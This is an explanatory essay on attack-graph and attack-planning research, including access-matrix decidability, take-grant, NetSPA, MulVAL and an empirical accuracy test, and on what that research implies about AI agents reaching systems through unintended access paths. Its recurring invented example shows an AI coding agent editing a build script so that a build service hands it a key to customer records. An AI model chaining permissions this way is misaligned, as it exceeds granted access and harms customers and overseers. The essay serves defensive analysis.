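# What attack-graph and attack-planning research shows about how AI agents find unintended access paths

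## What attack graphs and attack planning are

An attack graph is a computed map of the steps an intruder could take through a computer system to reach something its owners want to protect. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define it as a compact representation of every path through a system that achieves the intruder's goal. Attack planning gives the same kind of model to an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The planner usually returns one workable sequence rather than every path. Security teams use both methods alongside penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Both methods are useful because weaknesses that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

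Most of this research is older than AI agents, which are language models that complete tasks using tools such as a browser, files or other programs. But an agent holds permissions just as an employee or a program does, and these can combine with the permissions of other people and programs in ways nobody planned. So we can ask what nearly three decades of work on attack graphs and planning predicts about AI agents that reach systems nobody meant them to reach. We can also ask whether an organisation could run the same computation on an agent's permissions and close the unwanted paths before deploying it.

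### A build script and a records store

A principal is anything that can hold permissions, whether a person, a program, a service account (an account that belongs to a piece of software) or an AI agent. In an invented example, a company has two principals. One is an AI agent that helps the developers maintain their code. The other is a build service, which turns source code into finished programs by following a list of instructions called the build script.

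The agent is allowed to edit the build script because repairing failed builds is part of its job. The build service runs whatever the script contains. The service can read a key because some builds need sample data, and that key opens the store where the company keeps its customer records. Each arrangement is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent reach records that nobody gave it access to. An administrator who looked up the agent's own permissions would find only the build script.

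To see what the arrangements allow together, an analyst writes each possible action down as a step, with the conditions it needs (its preconditions) and what it gains (its effects). A dependency graph then links every fact and every step to what it needs and what it gives. In words, the graph for this company looks like this:

| Step | Needs | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the script | The agent may edit the script | The agent decides what the script contains |
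| The service runs the script | The agent decides what the script contains; the service runs the script | The agent directs the service |
| The service reads the key | The agent directs the service; the service can read the key | The agent has use of the key |
| The key opens the store | The agent has use of the key; the key opens the store | The agent reaches the records |

The table shows, from top to bottom, an access path, which is a chain of steps by which a principal reaches a resource. It is an unintended access path because the people who set the permissions did not mean to allow it.

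Each step requires everything in its middle column, and each step after the first also requires the effect of the step above it, so removing any one requirement blocks the path. If the agent loses the right to edit the script, it cannot direct the service. If the service runs only scripts that a person has checked, the agent's edit alone has no effect. If the service cannot reach the key, the agent gains nothing useful by directing it. If the key opens only a store of dummy records, the agent gets only those. Some of these repairs would inconvenience the developers much more than others, and the graph alone doesn't help in choosing among them.

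Real systems tend to have more than one path. Suppose the agent could also edit a template that the build service loads. Removing the agent's access to the script would then leave the path through the template open, while moving the key would close both. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing (2004) choose repairs by looking for the smallest set of actions that includes at least one from every path, so that removing them leaves the intruder no path. The problem is NP-complete (no known method solves every large case quickly), so they use standard approximations.

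A state graph shows the same information, but each node represents a state of the whole system. The graph for the build script has five states in a row, from before the agent acts to when it reaches the records, because the four steps can happen in only one order. When steps are independent, a state graph can be much larger than a dependency graph. Ten permissions that an agent could pick up in any order add ten steps to a dependency graph but produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states in a state graph.

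Dependency graphs usually achieve this efficiency by assuming that a principal never loses what it has gained. Models that make this assumption are called monotonic. The assumption suits the build script, because reading the key does not take away the right to edit the script, but it suits other cases badly. In *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, Lippmann and Ingols (2005) point out that a monotonic model cannot represent an attack that disables a service needed for a later step.

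An automated planner would take the company's starting permissions and the goal "the agent reaches the records", and return the four steps in order. Reachability analysis needs no goal because it computes everything a principal could eventually reach from where it starts, so it works better when nobody has thought to worry about the records.

### From whiteboards to software

Red teams, the groups an organisation asks to attack it as an outsider would, drew their attack graphs by hand. Wing's summary paper *Scenario Graphs Applied to Security* describes drawings that filled whiteboards from floor to ceiling and wall to wall, with missing attacks, duplicated paths and irrelevant boxes. Sheyner and Wing reproduce one that a red team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, drew for a military experiment. Each box is a single action by the intruder, and each route from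 top to bottom is a complete attack.

The idea of computing such paths is older than the name "attack graph". Baldwin (1987), in *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security*, built a program at MIT that worked out which privileges each user of a Unix computer could gain, directly or through other users, and compared the results with what the site wanted to allow. It looked for problems caused by people's settings rather than by software bugs. Such problems could arise even when every trusted program met its specification. About twice a month, the prototype caught a wrongly changed setting that let untrusted users take complete control of a machine. The program was just as useful to intruders. On one undergraduate computer, the staff ran it every Friday morning and eventually discovered that intruders were running it every Thursday evening.

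Historians of the field usually start with *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998), which credits the basic idea to the pair's Sandia colleague Fred Cohen. The proposed system takes templates of known attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. A program matches the templates against the network and the profile, then links the steps that fit. Each link has a weight, such as a probability of success or a cost, so ordinary shortest-path algorithms can find the easiest attacks. Links can represent actions by the intruder or by an "unwitting assistant", such as the build service in the invented company. Phillips and Swiler said they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

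The attacker profile has a counterpart for AI agents. A graph of what an agent could reach depends on its model's abilities as well as the agent's permissions, and a step that one model can't carry out may be easy for its successor.

Lippmann and Ingols list a program that automatically built attack graphs for a single Unix machine by 1999, and a proof-of-concept tool for small networks from 2001. Automatic generation is nevertheless usually dated to 2002, when Sheyner, Haines, Jha and colleagues published a generator in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* and judged drawing by hand impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. By 2004, Skybox Security had developed a commercial product that generated attack graphs. People also kept drawing the graphs on whiteboards after 1998, and Jha, Sheyner and Wing still described this as current practice in 2002.

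Planning appeared in commercial products later. According to Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, Core Security has used an automated planner in its penetration-testing product since 2010. Hoffmann thinks the planner is more useful for finding attacks than for carrying them out, because it directs security staff to the few places in a very large system that most need their attention.

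### Attack trees and attack graphs

The attack tree, a close relative of the attack graph, comes from Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal is at the root, and the ways of achieving it branch out below. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, but other goals in the tree have several requirements. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to be listening and also has to get the owner to say it aloud. Given a cost for each of the lowest branches, an analyst can calculate the cost of every goal above them. A goal with alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a goal with several requirements costs their sum.

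To fill in the branches, Schneier says to try to think of every attack on the goal, add them all to the tree, then give it to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. He acknowledges that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

The security officer of the invented company might write a tree for the goal "someone reads the records without authority", with branches for stealing an administrator's password, bribing an employee, and breaking into the store directly. If the officer doesn't think of the build service, the tree will have no branch for it, and calculations on the other branches won't add one. A program that has the four steps as separate entries will link them even if nobody has thought of the whole chain.

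Hoffmann distinguishes attack trees from methods that derive attack paths from separately described steps, because only the latter can find attacks that nobody foresaw. The user of an attack tree writes the hierarchy, and the computer only calculates how costs and probabilities pass through it. This takes less computation but "cannot find unexpected attacks, arising from unforeseen combinations of atomic actions".

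Hoffmann complains that researchers use both terms for many different things, and Lippmann and Ingols count Schneier's trees among the attack graphs. Software can also produce trees. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for generating both, because the manual work becomes tedious in a large enterprise. The shape of the diagram therefore matters much less than whether a person wrote the paths down or a program worked them out.

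### Unforeseen combinations and unforeseen steps

The path from the build script to the records is an unforeseen combination of steps that were each already in the model. Baldwin found a real example at MIT. Any user of the machine could go through two other people's accounts to reach a third person's, whose operator privileges were usually enough to take over the whole computer. Each step was possible because someone had left a file or directory open to others. Most of the mistakes the program caught had three or more levels of indirection, which Baldwin considered very hard to find by hand. Phillips and Swiler expected that in networks, too, pieces of known attacks could combine into new ones, and that a path could be dangerous even if no single part of it was vulnerable.

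An unforeseen step is one that is missing from the model. Suppose the invented build service also copies the key into a log file that the agent can read. If nobody has recorded that logs can contain keys, no analysis of the model will find that path. Someone relying on the analysis would also conclude that removing the agent's right to edit the script fixes the problem completely, even though the agent could still get the key from the log.

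Lippmann and Ingols found this kind of error in a published tool from George Mason University, which was among the most capable of its day. In the tool's worked example, an intruder who had captured a web server needed to copy more software onto it. The model contained only one program for copying files, so the tool's analysis listed removing that program as one way to protect the target. This advice was wrong because the server had many other ways to bring files in that the model left out. Lippmann and Ingols preferred a cruder step, which assumes that an intruder can bring tools to any machine already captured. Such steps cover many details that nobody has listed, but they may show paths that would fail in practice.

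Claims that an attack graph is complete apply only to the model it was built from. Sheyner and Wing promise that their generator misses no attack, but Wing says more precisely that the graph contains every execution *of the model* that violates the security requirement. Hoffmann concludes that finding no attack in the model does not prove the system safe. Such a proof would need a model that matches the real system exactly or allows at least everything the real system allows, and Hoffmann considers both infeasible for large modern networks that keep changing.

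An attack graph computed before deployment can show an AI agent's unforeseen path to a system if every step in that path is already on record. It would miss a path that depends on an unforeseen step, such as using a tool in a way nobody had listed. Even a correct path shows only that the agent could take it, not whether it would. If the graph shows no path, the agent may have none, or the model behind the graph may be missing a step, and the result looks the same in both cases.

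## What theory says about computing who can reach what

Even an analyst who has recorded every possible step in a system still has to work out where the steps lead, and for some systems no computer program can do this reliably. Three computer scientists proved this in 1976, more than twenty years before Phillips and Swiler proposed their attack graphs. The proof depends on what the steps can do, however, and with a few restrictions on them, a short calculation can answer the same question.

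### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row belongs to a principal (the paper's term is "subject") and each column to an object, which can be a file or another principal. Each cell lists the rights that the row's principal has over the column's object, such as reading it or owning it.

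The matrix changes when someone runs a command. A command has a list of conditions, which can only check that certain rights are present, and a list of changes to make if the conditions hold. A change can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a principal or an object. In one of the paper's examples, a process named Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so becomes their owner. Sam then gives another process, Joe, the right to execute Code and read Data. The command for sharing a file checks only that Sam owns it, then adds the new right to Joe's cell for that file.

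The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, although many leaks are harmless, since people use computers partly to share things. To get a useful answer, an analyst first removes from the matrix any principals who could pass the right on but are trusted by the owner not to. In the company with the build script, the analyst would remove the administrators and then check whether the right to read customer records could still appear in the agent's row.

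### Why no program can answer every safety question

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape. No program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues proved that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can answer every safety question.

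The construction represents each square of a Turing machine's tape as a principal, and the symbol on that square as a right the principal has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each principal owns the next, which keeps the squares in order. Each instruction becomes a command that checks the rights at the machine's position, deletes the old symbol and state, and enters the new ones. If the machine moves onto a square it has never visited, the command also creates a principal for it. At most one command can run at a time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right representing the final state therefore leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state.

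Questions like this are undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer all of them correctly. UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), a page of course notes, describes the set of unsafe systems as "recursively enumerable", which means that a program that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually find any leak there is. If there is no leak, the program may run forever, and someone waiting for it can't tell whether it will still find one.

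Harrison and colleagues mostly considered whether a right could appear anywhere new. A security officer usually has a narrower question, such as whether a particular agent could gain access to particular records. Several later papers asserted that this narrower question was also undecidable. Tripunitara and Li (2006) knew of no proof of this, so they provided one in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

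### Restrictions on the commands

Harrison and colleagues did find that a program can always determine whether a leak is possible if each command makes only one change. The size of the matrix then limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak, so a program can try every sequence up to that limit. They thought the result had little practical use, because even creating a file on a Unix machine takes two changes, one to create it and one to record its owner.

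They also made an error in their proof, which several textbooks repeated. They assumed that an analyst could ignore commands that remove rights, because no condition ever requires a right to be absent. But under their definition, a right leaks whenever it enters a cell that lacked it just before. Deleting a right and then restoring it therefore counts as a leak, which an analysis that ignores deletions could miss. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, and its conclusion still holds.

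Lecture slides from Purdue University and the UC Davis notes list what happens under other restrictions:

| Restriction on the commands | Can a program always answer? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything, and each has only one condition | Yes |
| Each makes only one change | Yes, but the problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one |
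| They never create anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally believe these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Banning deletion doesn't help enough if principals can still create things and commands can have two conditions. Two conditions is not many, since three of the four steps in the build-script example need at least two facts. Banning creation helps because the matrix then keeps the same number of cells, so it has finitely many possible states.

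### The take-grant model

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that people often called systems secure without proof, and that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways. They studied one set of rules instead of every possible set, and this work produced the take-grant model. Snyder (1980) developed the model further in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

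The model is a graph in which each arrow carries the rights one thing has over another, such as a principal's rights over a file. Objects can hold rights too. For example, a key can hold the right to open a store. A principal with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing holds. A principal with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the principal holds. The only other changes principals can make are to create new principals and objects and to give up rights they have.

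An analyst could describe the invented company's build system this way. The agent controls the build service through the script, so it has the take right over the service. The service has the take right over the key, and the key has the right to read the records. The agent takes the service's right over the key, then uses that right to take the key's right to read the records.

To find out whether a principal can gain a right, a program looks for someone who already has it, and then for a chain of take and grant arrows between them. If everything in the graph is a principal, any unbroken chain is enough, whichever way its arrows point. For example, Ann can get a right from Ben if he cooperates, even if her only link to him is a grant right, which lets her give him rights but not take his. Under Snyder's rules, Ann creates a new object over which she has both take and grant rights, and gives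 Ben the grant right over it. Ben uses that to give the object one of his own rights, and Ann takes it from the object. When the graph also contains objects, which can't act, the conditions on the chain are stricter. The test still runs in linear time, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long.

The chain test assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates. Snyder therefore added a test for theft, in which a principal gains a right although nobody who held it at the start grants it to anyone. The test still allows the owner to act in other ways, because a thief could trick the owner into helping. Snyder also worked out the size of the smallest conspiracy that could move a right, counting everyone who must act. In the build-script company, the conspiracy has one member, because the agent makes both moves.

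Take-grant is fast partly because its four rules can express little. An analyst can't use them to require a manager's approval for a transfer, or to let someone share one right but not another. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems, but only with the proper extensions.

### When nothing is lost

Attack-graph researchers made the problem manageable in a different way. They still let a step describe almost anything, but assumed that an intruder never gives up an ability once gained. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) introduced this monotonic assumption to attack graphs. The assumption keeps dependency graphs small.

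The assumption saves so much work because no step can block another or undo its effects. A program therefore doesn't have to choose between steps or track their order. It can take every step whose conditions hold, add the effects to what the principal has, and repeat until a round adds nothing new.

Suppose the analyst at the invented company adds a fifth rule to the four in the build-script table: an agent that can use the payroll key can open the payroll system. No build needs the payroll key, so the build service can't read it. The program checks all five rules in every round, using only what the agent had when the round began.

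| Round | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| 1 | It decides what the script contains |
| 2 | It directs the build service |
| 3 | It has use of the key to the records store |
| 4 | It reaches the customer records |
| 5 | Nothing, so the program stops |

The whole computation takes 25 rule checks. The fifth round adds nothing, so no later round would, and no sequence of these five steps can take the agent to the payroll system.

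The work that monotonic analysis avoids grows quickly with the size of the model. A system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states. With 50 rules, a monotonic analysis needs at most 21 rounds, or about 1,000 rule checks, because every round except the last must add at least one of the 20 facts. With 40 facts and the same 50 rules, the possible states exceed a trillion, while the checks rise to about 2,000. The state counts are upper limits, and many systems can reach only a small fraction of their states, as in the original build-script example, which reaches five.

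### Where the monotonic assumption fails

Hoffmann considers the monotonicity assumption reasonable for most attacks, because intruders usually keep what they gain, such as passwords and access rights. The assumption fails when a right expires or is used up. Suppose an agent has a one-time code that could open either of two systems. In a monotonic model, the agent still has the code after using it, so the graph may show a path that needs both systems, although the agent could only open one.

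Approvals can also exclude one another. A company might let an agent write changes to the build script, or approve other people's changes, but never approve a change it wrote. The approval step then requires that the agent did not write the change, and the round-by-round method cannot represent a condition that something be absent. If the analyst leaves the condition out, the graph will show the agent approving its own work.

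Detection is a more drastic loss, because someone who notices the agent's second step might suspend its account and take away everything it had gained. Hoffmann leaves detection out of the models altogether, and mentions as another exception that some attacks crash the machine they are meant to capture. In the example network that Jha and colleagues analysed, one attack captures a machine but also stops its remote-login service, a loss that a state graph can record.

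In these examples, the monotonic analysis finds too many paths. Any path that works when principals can lose things also works when they can't, provided that no step requires something to be absent. So a path in the graph may be a false alarm, but if the list of steps is complete and the graph shows no path, no real path exists.

The proviso can matter, for example, when an agent can edit a file only while it is unlocked and the file starts out locked. If someone later releases the lock, that removes the fact "the file is locked" from the model. A program that ignores losses treats the file as locked forever and misses the path. The analyst can avoid this mistake by recording "the file is unlocked" as a fact that a step can add.

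*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* proposes a compromise between monotonic methods and methods that search through whole states. It criticises the first as "unable to represent real-world situations" and the second as too slow for large networks.

### Planning with and without losses

Losses make planning harder in a similar way. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) analysed a simple planning language in which every action, like a step in an attack graph, has preconditions and effects. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

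One reason is that a plan may have to undo and redo its own work many times. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied actions with a single precondition and a single effect, either of which can be the absence of a fact. They proved by computer that with just five facts, the shortest plan for some goals takes 29 actions. With six facts, the longest such plan takes 39, and checking that none is longer took about two weeks on one processor core. If actions could never remove a fact, five facts would never require more than five actions. As of February 2026, the exact complexity of even this simple kind of planning was unknown.

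Bylander found that planning is much easier when actions never remove facts. No action needs to happen more than once, and the shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts. If the preconditions only require facts to be present, a program can find a plan in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If preconditions can also require a fact to be absent, the problem becomes NP-complete. Gaining one fact may then block an action that the plan needs later, so the planner has to choose which facts to gain, as it would with approvals that exclude one another.

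Finding the *shortest* plan can be NP-complete even when nothing gained is lost and each action has one precondition and one effect. The difficulty arises when there are many goals, because an early action may help with several of them and the planner has to work out which actions to share. With one goal, the problem is an ordinary shortest-path search. Hoffmann points out that Core Security's commercial planner uses a model of this form, in which an intruder moves from one captured machine to the next. In a model whose actions need several preconditions at once, a program can quickly find out whether an agent has a path to the records, but may take far longer to find the easiest one.

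### Finding the smallest repair

Once an analyst knows that paths to the records exist, someone has to decide which steps to remove. A proposed repair is easy to test. Jha and colleagues delete the steps it affects from the graph and check whether any route to the goal remains, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete, and Sheyner and Wing use approximations for it. Jha and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to minimum hitting set, the problem of choosing as few items as possible while including at least one from every set in a collection. Here, each set contains the steps an intruder uses on one path. Removing one step may block many paths, some of which another removal would also block, so a program can't find the best combination by judging each step separately. The number of sets can also be enormous. In one small graph that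 Jha and colleagues drew, the intruder can use or bypass each of *n* steps, which gives 2ⁿ sets.

They therefore suggest a greedy method. It removes the step that appears in the most sets, discards every set containing that step, and repeats until no sets remain. This is quick if the graph has no loops and no path uses the same step twice, but it may not find the smallest set of steps to remove.

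Suppose six paths lead to the company's records. Three depend on the build service's access to the key, and the other three on a reporting service's access to it. Four of the six, two through each service, also depend on a shared password. Removing both services' access to the key would block all six paths with two repairs. The greedy method starts with the password because it appears on four paths. That leaves one path through each service, so the method needs two more repairs, for a total of three.

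Jha and colleagues give a limit on how much larger the greedy answer can be than the best one. If no step appears in more than *d* sets, the greedy answer is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*d* times the size of the best one. In this example *d* is 4, so the limit is about 2.08. The limit rises slowly with *d* and is only about 7.5 when *d* is 1,000.

The choice is more complicated if one security measure, such as a software upgrade, can remove several steps. Finding the fewest measures that remove a given set of steps is then another hitting-set problem.

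### Agents that can create files, accounts or programs

Harrison and colleagues' proof requires an unlimited supply of new principals, one for each new square of the Turing machine's tape. An AI agent that can register accounts and start programs could provide them. A list of 20 facts would never be final for such an agent, because each new account adds more. Bylander describes a similar requirement in planning. David Chapman proved that planning is undecidable in a language whose actions can introduce new objects, but later researchers found that this holds only if the supply of objects is infinite.

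The question of who can reach what can sometimes be answered even when principals can create new accounts. The take-grant model allows unlimited creation and still has a linear-time test. A new account in that model starts with no rights and can only relay rights between principals whom a chain already connects. So it matters what rights an organisation gives new accounts automatically. If every new account at the invented company can read a shared folder, the agent may gain access by creating one. Capping the number of accounts makes the question answerable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues note that the answer can still be hard to compute.

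New programs are a further problem because the access matrix comes with a fixed list of commands, and creating a principal doesn't add to that list. An agent might write a program that lets other people do something they couldn't do before, such as fetch files on request. An analysis of the old list would miss this step however much computing time it had.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, applies the ideas behind the safety question to groups of AI agents. The proposal links two agents when their combined reach exceeds a threshold the organisation chooses and they can either communicate directly or one can write something the other can read. A program then follows the links to find which permissions could combine. The computation stays manageable because it uses a finite catalogue of actions, so the analysis doesn't cover anything an agent creates outside that catalogue.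 Parisel takes a link to mean that influence is possible, and doesn't claim that one agent could actually make the other act.

All these complexity results concern the worst case. Harrison and colleagues compare the safety question with checking whether a grammar is ambiguous, meaning that some sentence has two readings. No program can check every grammar, but language designers can prove that a particular programming language has an unambiguous grammar, and a standard test works for most such languages. Harrison and colleagues couldn't find a similar test that covers most permission systems. Planning programs solve many large problems quickly, even though planning in general is PSPACE-complete. An organisation can't tell from the theorems alone whether its own permissions are a hard case, so it has to run the analysis and see whether the program finishes.

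## Attack-graph generators on test networks and real ones

Early attack-graph generators could take hours to analyse a handful of machines. By 2006, researchers had programs that could handle a thousand or more, at least in simulations. The first known comparison between a generator's predictions and the results of real attack attempts did not appear until 2015, and the predictions did badly.

### A model checker that finds every attack

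A model checker is a program that tests whether a model of a system, such as a hardware circuit or communication protocol, can ever break a stated rule. When it finds a violation, it normally prints one example of the steps that lead there. For *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues modified the model checker NuSMV to return every violation. If the rule is that an intruder never takes full control of a certain machine, the violations form an attack graph. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted the full paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* for the US Air Force.

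The user gives the program a rule and a description of the network, including its machines, the services they run, their weaknesses, and which machines can connect to one another. The description also lists the attacks available to the intruder, the conditions and effects of each, and which ones would set off the network's alarm. The program finds every state the network can reach, keeps those from which the intruder can still succeed, and draws the transitions between them to produce a state graph.

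The researchers tested the program on an artificial network with two target machines behind a firewall and four kinds of attack. Each state of the network consisted of 91 yes-or-no values, so 2⁹¹ states were possible, but the network could reach only 101 of them. The program finished in about five seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four attacks, several weaknesses and more flexible firewall settings. The number of reachable states rose to 6,190, and the program took two hours to produce a graph with 68,364 edges. Model checking took only five minutes of that time, and the rest was spent constructing the graph, a step the researchers were still trying to speed up.

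Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, hoped that advances in model checking would make large attack graphs possible. When other researchers tried their tool on a network of 10 machines with five weaknesses each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges, according to *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006). Many of the graph's paths differed only in the order of unrelated steps.

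For a very small network, researchers can use a state graph to answer questions that they couldn't answer with a simpler graph, such as how likely an intruder is to succeed without setting off the alarm. Sheyner and colleagues gave each attack an arbitrary probability of detection and calculated that an intruder who chose the best route would reach the goal unnoticed 20% of the time. Monitoring the link between the two target machines would reduce this to 2.5%, while monitoring the final target would only reduce it to 16%. Someone with different estimates of the detection rates might find that monitoring the link isn't the better option.

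### NetSPA

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built a generator called NetSPA for much larger networks. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) reports that the team began with the algorithms but soon found that system administrators would only let them test a tool that met certain practical requirements. An attack graph would show an intruder how to break in, so the program had to run on site, preferably on a computer with no network connection. Administrators also had little time to enter data by hand.

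NetSPA therefore imports most of its data from firewall settings, public databases of software weaknesses, and vulnerability scanners, which check machines for known weaknesses. An administrator only has to enter by hand how the parts of the network connect.

For each weakness, the program records only whether an intruder can exploit it from another machine or needs an account on the same one, and what level of control this gives. It assumes that an intruder will exploit every weakness within reach. Lippmann and colleagues made this worst-case assumption because the available databases were inconsistent and incomplete. They also cite an analysis that found about 70% of the weaknesses announced in the first half of 2004 were easy to exploit.

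NetSPA works out which machines can connect through the firewalls, then traces how an intruder could move from one compromised machine to the next. It tests the effect of repairing each machine on its own and certain groups of machines together. It ranks these repairs by how much of the network's value they would protect from the intruder, using values that the administrator can assign to the machines. Administrators get a short list of recommended repairs, so they don't have to read the graph.

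Firewalls unexpectedly caused duplication in the graphs. Suppose an intruder can reach a web server and a database server through a firewall, and can attack the same 200 desktop computers from either one. The graph has to include the desktops twice to show what happens if an administrator repairs only one of the servers. Two firewalls in a row make the duplication worse, and in one example a network of 12 machines produced a graph with 120 nodes. Lippmann and colleagues reduced the duplication by grouping machines that an intruder could capture from the same places and to the same degree. The grouped graph is much smaller, but it can't show the effect of repairing a single machine within a group.

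The researchers measured NetSPA's speed on simulated networks, using a desktop computer with a 1.8 GHz processor. In the simplest simulation, every machine could connect to every other, and 5% of the machines had a weakness that gave an intruder full control.

| Simulated machines | Seconds to build the graph | Seconds to produce recommendations | Total seconds, including loading and saving data |
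|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 8,000 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| 64,000 | 292 | 216 | 1,163 |
| 128,000 | 1,166 | 834 | 3,877 |

Doubling the network from 64,000 to 128,000 machines quadrupled the time needed to build the graph, because the number of pairs of machines also roughly quadrupled. Even so, the largest run took just over an hour. NetSPA also handled simulated networks of more than 40,000 machines with a more realistic structure of firewalls and subnetworks.

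Lippmann and colleagues also tried NetSPA on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, one at a military site and two at Lincoln Laboratory. Each analysis took a few minutes. The scanners had typically reported weaknesses on hundreds of machines, which would have taken administrators a long time to check. NetSPA usually narrowed these down to fewer than ten machines that an outside intruder could use as stepping stones.

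People who examined those machines by hand found incorrect firewall rules and servers that needed software updates. They also found that some of the weaknesses reported by the scanners didn't exist. Local analysts then either fixed the problems or concluded that the network was already secure against outside attacks. Confidentiality agreements kept Lippmann and colleagues from publishing more detail. The trials are good evidence that NetSPA helped administrators find real mistakes quickly, but much weaker evidence that the networks were secure afterwards, because the researchers describe no break-in attempts that might have revealed paths it missed.

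### MulVAL

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) represents a network as facts and logical rules written in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. A scanner on each machine supplies facts about that machine's weaknesses and settings, and other facts describe which connections the firewalls and routers allow. Administrators enter the users' accounts by hand, along with a policy that lists who may access which data. MulVAL treats any access that the policy doesn't allow as a violation, so it searches directly for unintended access paths.

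The 2005 version had 24 rules. They describe general methods of attack, so a newly discovered software bug usually requires only a new fact, not a new rule. Some rules don't involve a bug. Under one of them, an intruder who can change files in another user's directory can gain that user's privileges, because the user might run one of the changed files. The path from the build script to the customer records starts in much the same way.

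MulVAL applies the rules to the facts to work out every access an intruder could gain, and compares the results with the policy. In this model, an intruder never loses anything already gained, which limits the computation needed. Ou and colleagues report that the analysis takes seconds for networks with thousands of machines once the facts have been collected. They also ran MulVAL on a real network with hundreds of users and found that software weaknesses allowed access the policy prohibited. The administrators then took steps to fix the problem.

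The rules covered weaknesses that let an intruder gain privileges or shut down a service. They didn't cover weaknesses that only leak or alter data, because the vulnerability database didn't specify which data an intruder could read or change. Ou and colleagues calculated that 84% of the weaknesses in the database were of the kinds the rules covered.

The first version of MulVAL could list attack paths one at a time, but a real network of only 20 machines had too many to list. In 2006, Ou and colleagues solved this by producing a dependency graph, in which many paths can share the same facts and steps. They generated graphs for simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, all connected to one another, on an ordinary computer with one gigabyte of memory. The running time grew at a rate between the square and the cube of the number of machines, so doubling the network made the program take four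 to eight times as long. A 2005 review had found no attack-graph system that had analysed more than 20 machines.

### A test against human attackers

These timings measure how quickly a program analyses the facts it receives. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested whether one tool's results were correct. They had found no published test of any attack-graph tool under realistic conditions. In the closest earlier study, researchers ran MulVAL repeatedly on seven servers and attributed changes in its results to changes in the servers, but did not compare the results with actual attacks.

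Sommestad and Sandström used a two-day security exercise in Sweden in November 2012. The networks belonged to eight fictitious organisations and contained 199 virtual machines running common software such as Windows, Linux and office programs. Scripts simulated employees browsing websites, sending emails and opening files. The researchers based the scripts on how 17 real office workers used their computers, but made them click every link and open every attachment they received.

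Two teams of security specialists, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, searched the networks for hidden keys. They used only publicly available tools and recorded 134 attempts to break in. The researchers compared some of the attackers' logs with screen recordings, and the two matched closely.

MulVAL took as input the results of Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and network details from the files the researchers had used to set up the network. It produced 495,360 attack paths and predicted that an outside intruder could take full control of 80 of the 199 machines. The attackers actually took full control of 40 machines.

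| MulVAL's prediction | Machines the attackers took over | Machines they didn't take over |
|---|---|---|
| Full control is possible | 6 | 74 |
| Full control is impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 8% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as possible targets and 29% of those it had marked as impossible. Its predictions matched the outcome for 91 machines, or 46%. Predicting that the attackers would fail everywhere would have been right for 159 machines, or 80%.

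The 74 machines that MulVAL marked as possible targets but the attackers didn't take over are hard to interpret. Some might have been taken over in a longer exercise or by a different team, because the attackers had only two days and rarely tried a reliable attack that was among MulVAL's paths. The other 34 errors are much clearer, because the attackers did something that the graph had marked as impossible.

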